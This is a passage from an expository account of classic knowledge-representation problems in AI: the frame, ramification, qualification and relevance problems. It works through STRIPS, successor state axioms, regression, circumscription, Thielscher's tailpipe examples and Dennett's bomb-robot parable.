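Box 1 stays at b, and STRIPS never has to prove this. Green's program had solved only a simpler version of the problem, which required two actions.

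STRIPS also needs little storage. It keeps one copy of the initial world model and, for each later model, records only which of the original facts are gone and which facts are new. This saves space because most facts describe walls, doors and rooms, which the robot cannot change.

Fikes and Nilsson tested STRIPS on three tasks in a corridor with four rooms. It found plans of four to six actions in one to two minutes each, and in all three the search applied only actions that were in the final plan. Theorem proving still took about three quarters or more of the time.

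### What STRIPS gives up

One of the three tasks was to turn on a light switch high on a wall. STRIPS found a plan in which the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs back on and turns on the light. (SRI's real robot could neither climb boxes nor operate switches.) Fikes and Nilsson attributed the unnecessary first climb to the search, which tended to follow one line of subgoals far before trying another.

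The same plan shows how much depends on the delete lists. The robot has to be next to a box to push it. Neither climbing onto the box nor climbing off deletes the fact that the robot is next to it, so STRIPS still has this fact after the robot climbs off. While the robot is on top of the box, the world model also places it next to the box. That does no harm here, but any false fact that a programmer forgets to delete will persist in the same way.

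It is not always clear what to delete, either. A world model can contain general laws and sentences with "or", and a deleted fact may be only one part of such a sentence. The 1970 note's rule was to delete the whole sentence, even though this might sometimes discard something true. Whenever the robot pushed a box, the rule, taken literally, would also discard the law that nothing is in two places at once. In their example, Fikes and Nilsson avoided this by assuming that the law belongs to every world model.

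Fixed lists also cannot describe an action whose effect depends on the situation. Suppose a button turns a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. The programmer has to write two actions with different preconditions. If the robot doesn't know whether the lamp is on, STRIPS can't prove either precondition, so it can't use either action, even though the robot could press the button.

Finally, persistence is no longer a premise and follows only from how the program uses the action descriptions. Descriptions of the delivery robot's four actions in this form don't imply that the wall stays white. STRIPS can therefore work out that the wall is white after a particular plan, but it has no premises from which to prove that the wall would stay white whatever the robot did.

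Planning research accepted these limits. In a later retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson wrote that for many years the field concentrated on this simple kind of problem and often used their representation. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which researchers now commonly write planning problems, has a "STRIPS fragment" that works the same way. In PDDL, carrying the parcel looks like this:

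```
(:action carry
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (door-open)
  :effect (parcel-in-b))
```

Closing the door has the effect (not (door-open)), which serves as a delete list. Anything not listed in the effects stays the same. The language definition includes this rule, so the programmer never writes it down.

The STRIPS fragment of PDDL is more restrictive than the original STRIPS in one respect. A PDDL problem lists the facts that are true at the start, and every unlisted fact is false (Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance, 2025, *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*). A planner can then check a simple precondition by looking it up, without a theorem prover. But the original STRIPS let a programmer state that the parcel is in one of two rooms without stating which, and the fragment does not.

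### One axiom for each fluent

Persistence can also be written back into the premises, without defaults. Lifschitz recounts that after the Yale shooting paper, most researchers looked for better ways to handle defaults, but a few noticed that effect axioms usually have the same logical form, so a simple procedure can generate the missing premises from them. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, gave this idea its now-standard form.

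The delivery robot's door has two effect axioms:

1. DoorOpen(result(open, s)). After the robot opens the door, it is open.
2. ¬DoorOpen(result(close, s)). After the robot closes the door, it is not open.

These hold for every situation s. To collect them, we rewrite them with a variable, a, for the action:

3. a = open → DoorOpen(result(a, s))
4. a = close → ¬DoorOpen(result(a, s))

If kicking also opened the door, the left side of line 3 would be "a = open ∨ a = kick".

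The next step is an assumption. It is that these axioms name everything that can change whether the door is open:

5. ¬DoorOpen(s) ∧ DoorOpen(result(a, s)) → a = open
6. DoorOpen(s) ∧ ¬DoorOpen(result(a, s)) → a = close

If a door was closed and is now open, the action was opening it, and if it was open and is now closed, the action was closing it. Lifschitz calls such premises "explanation closure" axioms because they limit the possible explanations of a change.

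Lines 3 to 6 combine into one sentence, where ↔ means "if and only if":

DoorOpen(result(a, s)) ↔ a = open ∨ (DoorOpen(s) ∧ a ≠ close)

The successor state axiom for a door is that the door is open after an action if and only if the action was opening it, or it was open before and the action was not closing it. Switching on a lamp neither opens nor closes the door, so the axiom implies that the door is open afterward if and only if it was open before. The program can therefore derive the frame axiom for the lamp and the door, and no one has to write it.

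For any fluent F, the general form, which Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use as well, is

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ stands for all the conditions under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ for those under which an action makes it false. No action should satisfy both at once. The robot's other three fluents have these axioms:

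- ParcelInB(result(a, s)) ↔ (a = carry ∧ DoorOpen(s)) ∨ ParcelInB(s)
- LampOn(result(a, s)) ↔ a = switchOn ∨ LampOn(s)
- WallWhite(result(a, s)) ↔ WallWhite(s)

Four successor state axioms thus replace the robot's four effect axioms and 12 frame axioms. For the robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, 1,000 axioms replace 500 effect axioms and 99,500 frame axioms. Most of the 1,000 are very short because they share only 500 effects. Reiter's approach also uses one axiom per action to state when the action is possible, which brings the total to 1,100. It also needs the assumption that different names stand for different actions, since otherwise "open" and "close" could be one action. Writing this out would take 4,950 inequalities, but a program can apply it as a general rule.

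A new action that changes five fluents requires rewriting five of these axioms, whereas the old method required adding 995 frame axioms. But adding a premise about the new action is not enough. Suppose somebody tells the program that slamming the door closes it. This contradicts the existing door axiom, which implies that an open door stays open after any action except closing. Because the logic is monotonic, the program cannot withdraw the old conclusion, so the axiom has to be replaced with one generated from the longer list of effects. A program can do this automatically, but it is not quite the advice-taking that McCarthy hoped for.

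### Working back to the start

Successor state axioms let a program use regression, which turns a question about a later situation into a question about the initial one. The program replaces each fluent after an action with the right side of its axiom, which mentions only the situation before the action, and repeats this until the question mentions only the initial situation.

Suppose we want to know whether the parcel is in room B after the robot opens the door and carries it:

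ParcelInB(result(carry, result(open, s₀)))

| Step | What the program does | What is left to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies the parcel axiom to the last action, carry | (carry = carry ∧ DoorOpen(result(open, s₀))) ∨ ParcelInB(result(open, s₀)) |
| 2 | Drops carry = carry, which is true | DoorOpen(result(open, s₀)) ∨ ParcelInB(result(open, s₀)) |
| 3 | Applies the door axiom to the left part | open = open ∨ (DoorOpen(s₀) ∧ open ≠ close), which is true |
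| 4 | Applies the parcel axiom to the right part | (open = carry ∧ DoorOpen(s₀)) ∨ ParcelInB(s₀), which reduces to ParcelInB(s₀) |
| 5 | Joins the two parts again | True ∨ ParcelInB(s₀), which is true |

The plan therefore works from any starting situation. The program could have stopped at step 3, since one true part is enough. If the robot carries the parcel without opening the door first, regression leaves DoorOpen(s₀) ∨ ParcelInB(s₀), which is exactly the condition under which this second plan works. Both parts are false at the start, so the plan fails.

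If the robot switches the lamp on between opening the door and carrying, the program also has to prove that DoorOpen still holds after the lamp is switched on. Because switching the lamp on is neither opening nor closing, the door axiom reduces this in one step to whether DoorOpen held before the lamp was switched on. The program previously needed a frame axiom for this step.

By Reiter's regression theorem, a statement follows from all the premises exactly if its regressed form follows from the premises about the initial situation and the rule that different names stand for different actions. Demolombe, Herzig and Varzinczak adapted regression, in *Regression in Modal Logic*, to a logic with operators meaning "after action a, it must be true that".

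A program using regression never has to consider the colour of the wall, because the question does not depend on it. STRIPS works forward, computing each new world model from the last. But regression must still handle persistence one action at a time. In Thielscher's story of the poisoned tea, a program would have to take "the aunt is alive" back past each of the nephew's chores. The sentence can also grow as it is regressed, since one fluent may depend on several others and each of those on several more. Successor state axioms therefore solve the problem of writing down what stays the same, but only part of the problem of computing it.

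### Persistence in other formalisms

The event calculus, which Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, uses a timeline instead of situations. Its premises state which fluents are true initially, which events happen and when, and which fluents each event starts or ends. A fluent is true at a given time if it was true initially or an earlier event started it, and no event has ended it since. If the robot opens the door at time 1, switches the lamp on at time 2 and carries the parcel at time 3, the door is still open at time 3, because switching the lamp on does not close it. This method relies on the assumption that the lists of events and effects are complete. The event calculus can represent what actually happened. Brachman and Levesque point out that the basic situation calculus can only be used to reason about what would follow if somebody acted, and cannot state that an action has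 occurred or will occur.

Action languages let the programmer write short statements such as "carry causes parcelInB if doorOpen". The definition of the language determines which states can follow which. In the simplest languages, the next state contains whatever the action causes and is otherwise the same as the previous state. Persistence is built into the language, as in PDDL, but logicians designed action languages so that people can prove things about them. CCalc, which handled the shooting story correctly, takes its input in an action language.

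In answer set programming, persistence is a rule that the programmer writes. For Alice, who is in a room when Bob enters, the rule is

in₁(x) ← in₀(x), not ¬in₁(x)

If x was in the room before an action, and the program cannot derive that x is outside afterwards, then x is in the room afterwards. A matching rule covers people who were outside. Lifschitz ran a version of these rules in Prolog and queried who was in the room at the end, and the program returned Bob and Alice.

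The rule goes back to Reiter's 1980 paper on default logic, which contained a "frame default" that nobody tested for years. Hanks and McDermott's failed version in default logic used a default about abnormality instead. However, defaults directly about persistence fail in the same way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI, because the effect of shooting is written there as an implication, which also works backwards. Lifschitz instead uses one-way rules, like those in the Prolog version of the story.

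The frame default also proved practical. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, traces it to a 2001 line of code in the RCS/USA Advisor, a program that planned operations for the Space Shuttle's manoeuvring jets. The code keeps a wire's value the same from one moment to the next unless the program can derive that it has changed.

### Indirect effects

None of this settles what happens to a letter inside the parcel. With successor state axioms, the programmer can deal with it by working out the indirect effects in advance. One axiom covers everything that might be in the parcel:

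InB(x, result(a, s)) ↔ (a = carry ∧ DoorOpen(s) ∧ (x = parcel ∨ Inside(x, parcel, s))) ∨ InB(x, s)

After an action, x is in room B if it was there already, or if the robot has just carried the parcel through an open door and x is the parcel or something inside it. This rule gives the right result for the letter without contradiction. But if the robot can also push the parcel or send it down a chute, the programmer has to mention the contents again for each of those actions.

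It would be more economical to state once how the facts depend on each other. Such a premise is called a state constraint, because it holds in every situation. The difficulty is that a constraint does not distinguish causes from effects. The encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI describes an example by Fangzhen Lin, in which a suitcase is open if and only if both of its locks are open:

SuitcaseOpen(s) ↔ LeftOpen(s) ∧ RightOpen(s)

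Suppose the left lock is open, the right one is closed, and someone opens the right one. By persistence, the left lock stays open and the suitcase stays closed, but this violates the constraint that the suitcase is open whenever both locks are. Either the suitcase opens, as it would in reality, or it stays closed and the left lock snaps shut. Each outcome satisfies the constraint with one change besides the right lock, so a program that picks the outcome with the fewest changes could pick either.

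A causal rule supplies the missing direction. Having both locks open causes the suitcase to be open, but there is no rule by which a closed suitcase causes a lock to shut, so nothing causes the left lock to change. Several approaches to the ramification problem use rules of this kind, including the causal theories that CCalc runs. Alternatively, the programmer can treat "the suitcase is open" as an abbreviation for "both locks are open" and give it no persistence of its own, much as STRIPS separated derived facts from primitive ones. This works for the suitcase, but it requires a clean division between primitive and derived facts, and McCarthy doubted that common sense knowledge has one.

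Some constraints prevent an action instead of adding to its effects. If room B has space for only one parcel and already contains one, carrying in a second might push the first out, or it might be impossible. The constraint that the room never holds more than one parcel is compatible with either, so the programmer has to decide which is the case. More general methods only make that decision easier to state.

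### How far the problem is solved

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the frame problem, the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". Murray Shanahan, who wrote the entry, cites his own 1997 book and Lifschitz's article. Both men developed solutions, and Lifschitz describes his article as an account of one line of work, not a comprehensive history. But the claim doesn't depend much on their authority, because the methods are public and anyone can check the proofs. The claim is right in the sense that nobody has to write 99,500 frame axioms any more for the robot with 1,000 fluents, provided that certain conditions hold.

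The most demanding condition is that the list of causes is complete. The robot's door axiom implies that an open door stays open until the robot closes it. If a draught or a colleague closes it, the axiom is false, and in a monotonic logic the observation that the door is closed contradicts the premises. The programmer can add "someone else closes the door" as an action, but then the program can predict the door's state only if it is told about everyone's actions. Schubert's *Monotonic solution of the frame problem* suggests that the ultimate limitation may be the lack of a uniform way to decide which agents can affect which fluents, and that probabilistic methods are promising for this problem.

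Omissions are easy to make even in a very small domain. In Kalala and colleagues' example, an agent can unlock a door only if it is locked. But their axiom for "locked" lists pressing a button as the only way to end that state and omits the action "unlock". As printed, their premises imply that a locked door is still locked after someone unlocks it. No other premise contradicts this, so a theorem prover would not report an error.

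The vocabulary must also be fixed and well chosen. The philosopher Jerry Fodor coined the term "fridgeon" for any particle in the universe at a time when his fridge is on. Turning the fridge on makes every particle a fridgeon, so it is no longer obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. This causes no problem for representation, because a single successor state axiom covers every particle.

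Nelson Goodman's "grue" is a harder case. Something is grue if it is green before a certain future date or blue from that date on, so a green emerald is also grue today. If it stays green past the date, it stops being grue, and if it stays grue, it turns blue. A program that treats both properties as fluents that persist by default therefore gets two extensions, and the emerald changes colour in one of them. The encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI considers the example unrealistic because programmers normally choose a small set of important fluents, much as a statistician chooses variables, but adds that its author knows of no systematic account of how to choose them.

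The reduction also requires that each action change few fluents. If each of the 100 actions changed half of the 1,000 fluents, successor state axioms would still have to list 50,000 effects.

Shanahan's entry itself requires a full solution to handle concurrent actions, chance and continuous change as well as indirect effects. In each case the basic axioms need additions:

- With concurrent actions, effects can interact. Two robots that lift opposite ends of a table keep the soup on it level, whereas either robot alone would spill it. If one robot opens a door while another closes it, a version of the door axiom that simply allows several actions at once implies that the door ends up open, only because of how we wrote the formula. Schubert's method extends to simple worlds with several agents.
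- With chance, the right side of the axiom has nothing to refer to. Whether a coin lands heads does not depend on any fluent the programmer has named. A common remedy is to split the toss into two actions, one that gives heads and one that gives tails, and to let chance choose between them. Each action then has a definite effect, and the programmer can attach probabilities to the choice.
- With continuous change, persistence is the wrong assumption. The water level in a bath rises while the tap is running, although nobody is doing anything. The fluent that persists is that the tap is running, and a further premise gives the level as a function of the time since someone turned it on. This requires times in the language, which the basic situation calculus lacks.

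Researchers still build on these axioms. Kalala and colleagues give each action a time and add obligations, with legal contracts in mind. In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to have it locked again. Like any other fluent, the obligation persists until some action ends it. They also extend regression to cover obligations.

Banihashemi and colleagues start from an earlier framework for simplifying a detailed description of actions, for example by replacing "enter the user name" and "enter the password" with "log in". In that framework, a simplified theory is a sound abstraction only if the detailed theory implies the simplified theory's successor state axioms, translated into the detailed vocabulary. They had a language model write simplified descriptions in PDDL, which they checked with planning software and human experts rather than with this test.

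All of these methods also assume that an action has its stated effects. The parcel axiom implies that carrying the parcel through an open door always puts it in room B, which is false if the gripper loses its hold.

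## The qualification problem

A caller who still has his telephone can fail to reach his friend for other reasons. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven things that could spoil the call:

- The page with the number may be torn out.
- The caller may be blind.
- Someone may have deliberately inked out the number.
- The telephone company may have printed the entry incorrectly.
- The friend may have got the telephone only recently.
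- The telephone system may be out of order.
- The friend may suddenly become incapacitated.

A programmer could add a condition to the rules to exclude each of these difficulties. But McCarthy and Hayes could think of as many more as they wished, so they considered it impractical to exclude them one at a time.

In his paper on circumscription, McCarthy used the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. With enough such conditions, the rule for using a rowboat becomes almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another condition.

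McCarthy also imagined a person who never stops thinking of qualifications. In the puzzle he used, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that seats two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. This person, whom McCarthy calls a "dunce", suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge, since nobody told him there isn't one. Once the puzzler rules out bridges, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When he hears the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The statement of the puzzle does not logically exclude any of these possibilities.

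Later researchers usually discuss a car that can't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe. Hardly any driver checks for potatoes first, and even one who did couldn't be sure the pipe was still clear when starting the engine. Thielscher points out in *The Qualification Problem* that someone could block it while the driver is walking to the car door and sitting down.

### Too short or too long

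The delivery robot has a short rule: if the door is open, carrying the parcel puts it in room B. This rule is false because the parcel might be bolted to the floor. A longer rule would require the door to be open, the parcel not to be bolted down or too heavy, the gripper to work, and so on. Nobody can list every condition. Even a complete rule would be useless to the robot, because it would have to prove every condition before concluding that carrying works, and it has no way to check them all before it acts.

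The frame problem concerns the facts that an action does not change, whereas the qualification problem concerns whether the action has its expected effects. Once a programmer has chosen the actions and fluents, the list of frame axioms is long but finite, and successor state axioms replace it without any defaults. The list of obstacles is open-ended, since each new obstacle can require a new fluent. A solution to the qualification problem must also be nonmonotonic if the robot is to expect success from the short list of conditions and withdraw that expectation when it learns about the bolts. The two problems overlap where a successor state axiom assumes a complete list of causes, because an overlooked cause of change is much like an overlooked obstacle.

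The qualification problem also differs from ordinary uncertainty. A robot that doesn't know whether the door is open knows what it needs to find out, and it should look. Someone tossing a coin can name both outcomes. A driver turning the key usually has no doubt that the engine will start, but could not name everything that might prevent it.

### Attaching probabilities

One alternative is to give every sentence a probability. McCarthy and Hayes agreed that a program would eventually need to state the probabilities of events, but they had two objections to attaching a number to every sentence.

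They did not see how to do this for sentences with quantifiers in a way that matches how convinced people are. If each delivery has an independent 99.9% chance of success, the probability that the next 1,000 all succeed is only about 37%, and it approaches zero as the number of deliveries grows. Yet most people would rely on the general rule that the robot can carry parcels through open doors.

Their other objection was that people do not ordinarily have the information to assign probabilities. Few callers, for example, know how often someone inks out an entry in a telephone book. A formalism that required numerical probabilities therefore could not express what people know.

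McCarthy later considered the suggestion that the dunce's bridge is merely improbable. He found it hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given a story about missionaries and cannibals. His more important objection was that people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider bridges or sea monsters, and usually don't set out the possibilities to which they would have to assign probabilities.

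A defender of probability can answer much of this. A single number can cover obstacles that nobody has listed. If the robot has failed in one of every 1,000 deliveries, its 99.9% success rate reflects those failures even if nobody knows what caused them. Attaching the number to each delivery, rather than to the general rule, avoids the problem with quantifiers. Probabilities can also take account of new information. The chance of success can be 99.9% if the door is open, but zero if the parcel is also bolted down.

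Numbers are also useful for deciding what to check. If one tailpipe in a million is blocked, and a blocked one delays the driver by an hour, checking saves an average of only 0.0036 seconds. A pilot checks parts that are almost always in order because their failure would be far worse. A program that assumes success cannot tell which checks are worth making. It also concludes that all 1,000 deliveries will succeed, because it assumes that each one will.

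However, the robot cannot work out its chance of success with a bolted parcel from its success rate with ordinary ones. A programmer has to supply that probability, or the robot has to learn it from experience, and the same is true for every other obstacle. Probabilities are better for deciding whether to act, but using them still requires specifying which new information matters.

### Unless something is wrong

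McCarthy preferred to write a short rule with one general exception, such as "a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it." If the premises do not imply that something does, the program assumes that nothing does.

McCarthy admitted that a rule such as "A tool can be used for its purpose unless something prevents it" seems empty, since it appears to mean only that the tool can be used unless it can't. But he thought the rule was useful because it suggests making a plan to use the tool. The rule requires the language to treat the things that can be wrong with a boat as objects. He defended this by challenging anyone who wanted to avoid such objects to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in their favourite formalism.

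For the delivery robot, let AB(carry, s) mean that carrying is abnormal in situation s, because something keeps it from having its usual effect. The axiom for the parcel's location becomes

ParcelInB(result(a, s)) ↔ (a = carry ∧ DoorOpen(s) ∧ ¬AB(carry, s)) ∨ ParcelInB(s)

After an action, the parcel is in room B if it was there already, or if the robot has just carried it through an open door and nothing was abnormal. The known obstacles get a premise each:

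1. ∀s (Bolted(s) → AB(carry, s))
2. ∀s (TooHeavy(s) → AB(carry, s))
3. ∀s (GripperBroken(s) → AB(carry, s))

A further premise is that no action by the robot changes whether the parcel is bolted: Bolted(result(a, s)) ↔ Bolted(s). The program then circumscribes AB, which means it assumes an action is abnormal only where the premises require it.

Suppose first that there is no news about the parcel. The robot opens the door, which leads to situation s₁. All the premises can be true with AB false everywhere, so the program assumes that carrying is not abnormal in s₁. The door is open in s₁, so the program concludes that carrying the parcel will put it in room B.

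Now somebody adds the premise Bolted(s₀), that the parcel is bolted down at the start. Opening the door does not change this, so the parcel is still bolted in s₁, and premise 1 makes carrying abnormal there:

| | No news | Parcel bolted down |
|---|---|---|
| Door in s₁ | Open | Open |
| Parcel bolted in s₁ | Assumed not to be | Yes |
| AB(carry, s₁) | Assumed false | True |
| Parcel after carrying | In room B | Not in room B |

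The program withdraws its earlier conclusion without any change to the rule for carrying. If the robot also had an action that removes the bolts, and the axiom for Bolted were changed to match, the program could find a new plan to remove the bolts, open the door and carry the parcel.

The result depends on which predicates can vary when the program minimises abnormality. In the version of circumscription that McCarthy published in 1980, the program compares two models only if they agree on every predicate except the one it is minimising. A model in which the parcel is bolted is therefore compared only with models in which it is also bolted, and none of them is better. The program has to show separately that there are no bolts. Similarly, in McCarthy's example of moving a block, the program must establish that the two blocks are clear and that the one it wants to move is not too heavy. It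 may need another circumscription to assume that the block is light enough. Thielscher describes a later version in which all the other predicates can vary. The program then assumes that there are no bolts as well as no abnormality, as in the table.

### Preconditions implied by constraints

Some preconditions follow from other premises without being written into the action's rule. For example, a constraint may limit room B to one parcel. If carrying in a second parcel would not push the first one out, then "room B is empty" is a precondition of carrying a parcel there.

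Thielscher reports that some researchers, including Matthew Ginsberg and David Smith in a 1988 paper, narrowed the qualification problem to finding such implied preconditions. This is worthwhile because one constraint can supply preconditions for many actions. But Thielscher objects that the preconditions it finds are strict. A program must prove that room B is empty for its plan to be correct, whereas McCarthy's problem concerns conditions that a program may assume without proof. If "there is no potato in the tailpipe" were a strict precondition, the driver would have to check the tailpipe. The objection seems right, because finding more conditions to prove makes the long rule longer.

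### The potato that will not go in

In 1987, Lifschitz discovered a flaw in the default solution that closely resembles the Yale shooting problem. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, illustrates it with someone who puts a potato into a tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. Each action works unless it is abnormal. Inserting the potato would be abnormal if the potato were too heavy to lift, and starting the engine is abnormal if the tailpipe is blocked.

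Nothing suggests that the potato is too heavy, so people expect it to go in and the engine to fail. But the program can also avoid the engine's abnormality by assuming that the potato never went in:

| | Expected model | Anomalous model |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the potato in | Succeeds | Fails |
| Tailpipe | Blocked | Clear |
| Starting the engine | Fails | Succeeds |
| Abnormal action | Starting the engine | Putting the potato in |

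As in the shooting problem, both models are minimal, so the program cannot conclude that the engine will fail.

Another of Thielscher's examples shows that the problem can affect actions that have nothing to do with the obstacle. A robot can move a toy block, or it can glue the block to the table, after which moving the block is impossible. The situation calculus includes the situation that would follow from gluing even if the robot never glues anything. In that hypothetical situation, either moving the block is abnormal or the gluing failed. The gluing could have failed because the block was immovable at the start, or because the gripper was already broken. It therefore doesn't follow that the robot can move the block now. No action is possible in every minimal model, which leaves the robot "paralyzed".

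According to Thielscher, this happens because the program ignores causes. Putting a potato into the pipe causes the engine to fail, but nothing causes the potato to be too heavy. He therefore treats abnormality as a fluent. His program assumes that nothing is abnormal at the start, but accepts abnormalities that actions cause later as ordinary effects. Putting the potato in blocks the pipe as an indirect effect, and the engine won't start. Like other fluents, the blockage persists until something removes it. The program rejects a model in which the potato is too heavy, because that model needs an abnormality at the start.

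Preferring later abnormalities, as Shoham proposed for the shooting problem, also gives the right answer for the potato, because the engine fails after the potato goes in. Thielscher shows that this preference can fail, using an example that Erik Sandewall suggested. A driver parks in a neighbourhood where a "tail pipe marauder" is active and may put a potato in the pipe while the car stands there. Since no one can prove there is a potato, Shoham's method assumes there is none and predicts that the car will start. Thielscher's method treats both outcomes as possible results of waiting and makes no prediction about whether the car will start, which is more sensible when the danger is known.

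Using defaults to solve the frame problem can also interfere with solving the qualification problem. Suppose a program treats every change and every failed action as abnormal. When the robot tries to open the door, either the door changes or the action fails. Each outcome involves one abnormality, so the program can't conclude that the door opens. Thielscher avoids this by handling persistence without defaults. *A Circumscriptive Formalization of the Qualification Problem* (Kartha, 2001) instead combines solutions to both problems within circumscription, using nested abnormality theories. These divide the premises into blocks and minimise abnormality separately in each.

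### Explaining a failure

If an action fails unexpectedly, the program has to withdraw an assumption, and the premises can help it choose which one. Suppose a car won't start, and the only known causes are a blocked tailpipe, an empty tank, a weak battery and an engine fault. If the driver knows that the tailpipe is clear and the tank has petrol, Thielscher's method yields the conclusion that the battery is weak or the engine is faulty.

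A programmer can also rank the explanations for a failure. Toy blocks are presumably meant to be moved, so when a robot fails to lift one, Thielscher ranks a problem with the gripper as more likely than a problem with the block. He also covers obstacles that arise from outside during a plan, which the program assumes are absent until it has evidence otherwise.

Some failures prevent an action, while others leave it possible but spoil its effect. Thielscher calls the first kind a strong qualification, as when a robot with a broken gripper cannot move a block at all. He calls the second a weak qualification, as when the robot picks up a slippery block but drops it on the table. He treats accidents separately because they do not normally recur. A robot that drops a block once assumes an accident and tries again, but if it drops the same block a second time, it concludes that the block is the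 problem.

An action may fail in a way that none of the listed causes explains. In one of Thielscher's examples, a car fails to start, the driver waits, and then the car starts. Waiting has no effects, so any listed obstacle would still be there, and the two observations contradict the premises. He therefore lets the program classify the first failure as "miraculous", but only as a last resort. This keeps the premises consistent but does not explain the failure.

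Martin and Thielscher, in *Addressing the Qualification Problem in FLUX*, built a planner on this theory. FLUX is a programming language for reasoning about actions. The planner works in a cycle:

1. It makes a plan on the assumption that no unexpected obstacles arise.
2. The robot carries out the plan, and the program monitors each action. If they all succeed, explaining failures costs no extra computation.
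3. After a failure, the program withdraws one assumption at a time, starting with those that are most likely to be wrong. It goes back over the actions already carried out and looks for an obstacle that accounts for what the robot observed.
4. It adds this obstacle to its description of the current situation and makes a new plan.

They tested the program on a small LEGO robot that delivered objects between offices. The building was a sheet of cardboard, with black lines for the robot to follow and bright markers for the offices. When something unexpected happened, the program concluded that the robot had missed a marker much earlier. It worked out where the robot must be and found a plan to finish the deliveries.

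The program uses the same premises for planning, diagnosis and recovery, so the programmer does not have to write a separate routine for each failure. But the test is a demonstration in a very simple world with only two kinds of abnormality, and Martin and Thielscher give no success rate. The program also looks for a single new obstacle behind each failure, so it would miss a failure that only two obstacles together can explain.

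### From Glasgow to Moscow

In *Overcoming Unexpected Obstacles*, McCarthy (2001) returned to air travel with a plan to fly from Glasgow to Moscow via London. Flying has three stated preconditions: the traveller must be in the departure city, he must have a ticket, and the flight must exist. Other premises give the effects of losing a ticket and of buying one. The program circumscribes several predicates, including the one that represents which events occur, so it assumes that nothing happens on the way unless the premises imply it.

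These premises imply that the traveller reaches Moscow. McCarthy then adds one fact, that the traveller loses his ticket in London. The premises no longer imply that the plan works, because he has no ticket for the second flight, but they do imply that a longer plan works, in which he flies to London, buys a ticket and flies to Moscow. McCarthy gets this result without changing any earlier premise, which is close to what he wanted from the Advice Taker in 1958.

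McCarthy warned that the example was tentative. He had modified a formalism of Lifschitz's, and someone had told him the modification was incorrect, though he did not describe the error. The printed premises lack a rule that the traveller is no longer in Glasgow after he flies to London, so by persistence he finishes the journey in all three cities. Buying a ticket also has no stated preconditions, so the new plan works even if he has lost his wallet.

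The same note discusses conditions for a flight that no one would think of listing, such as that the traveller is wearing clothes, is not lame and speaks English. McCarthy considered summing them up in a single abnormality, as in the robot's rule for carrying, but found two faults. The programmer still has to mention each condition so that the program can assume it. And if the airline provides a wheelchair for a lame traveller, he can fly but still counts as abnormal, because the wheelchair doesn't cure his lameness in the way that removing the parcel's bolts removes the obstacle to carrying it. McCarthy suggested letting the program assume that nothing interferes, and requiring only that any exception be resolved, but he had not worked out the details of either idea.

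### What the default cannot do

The program proves only that an action will succeed if nothing is abnormal beyond what the premises require, and that condition may not hold in the real world. McCarthy observed that a puzzle, by convention, has no unmentioned bridges, so circumscription works there like a rule of inference. Someone facing the missionaries and cannibals problem at a real river would treat circumscription's result as a hypothesis. A cautious program could look for further facts before acting on that hypothesis, but McCarthy did not specify when it should stop looking.

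The program also can't represent an obstacle that its language has no words for. If the parcel freezes to the floor, a program without a predicate for ice can record that carrying failed, but only as an unexplained abnormality. It can't predict the failure or plan to melt the ice. Adding the predicate isn't enough without a premise that connects ice with carrying. Even if told that the parcel is frozen to the floor, the program will still conclude that it will deliver the parcel. The choice of predicates also affects the program's assumptions, because circumscription can give different results for the same facts stated with different predicates.

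Known obstacles create a computational problem. People start a car without thinking about potatoes in the tailpipe, but a standard theorem prover can assume that an action is normal only after checking this assumption against the premises about every listed obstacle. If the list has 10,000 obstacles, a robot must check all of them before it picks up a parcel. Thielscher left this problem open and suspected that solving it would take a different kind of computation, probably a parallel one, that ignores an obstacle until some information makes it relevant.

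A program could save time by reasoning from only part of what it knows. But whether its assumptions are true then depends on how well it finds the relevant statements, as McCarthy acknowledged in his example of moving a block.

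## Choosing the relevant premises

Bar-Hillel asked in 1958 how a machine with countless facts would pick out the few it needs. In the 1980s, philosophers who had read about the frame problem broadened his question to ask how a reasoner can tell what is relevant to a decision without first considering everything that is irrelevant. This is called the relevance problem, and it arises for people as much as for programs.

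In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates the problem of choosing relevant premises with a midnight snack. To make a turkey sandwich, he has to know that friction will keep the turkey between the slices of bread while he carries the plate. He also knows that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives, and trillions of other things. He thinks about hardly any of this, yet he would leave the turkey alone if someone told him it was poisoned, so his behaviour depends on far more information than he consciously considers. He also has to be quick. Dennett would not call a creature intelligent if it needed a million years to solve a problem.

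### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's best-known illustration is a story about a robot called R1, which learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. R1 knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon out would bring the bomb along. This is another example of the ramification problem, like the letter in the parcel.

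The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. R1D1's logic is correct, but its premises have endless consequences, and the rules of inference do not make it derive the useful ones first.

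The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of implications, when the bomb goes off. R2D1 has to derive an implication before it can label it, so labeling only adds to the work that R1D1 was already doing. Dennett quotes Minsky, who had warned that axioms about relevance leave a logical system with all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". A successful robot would have to ignore most of what it knows without examining it first.

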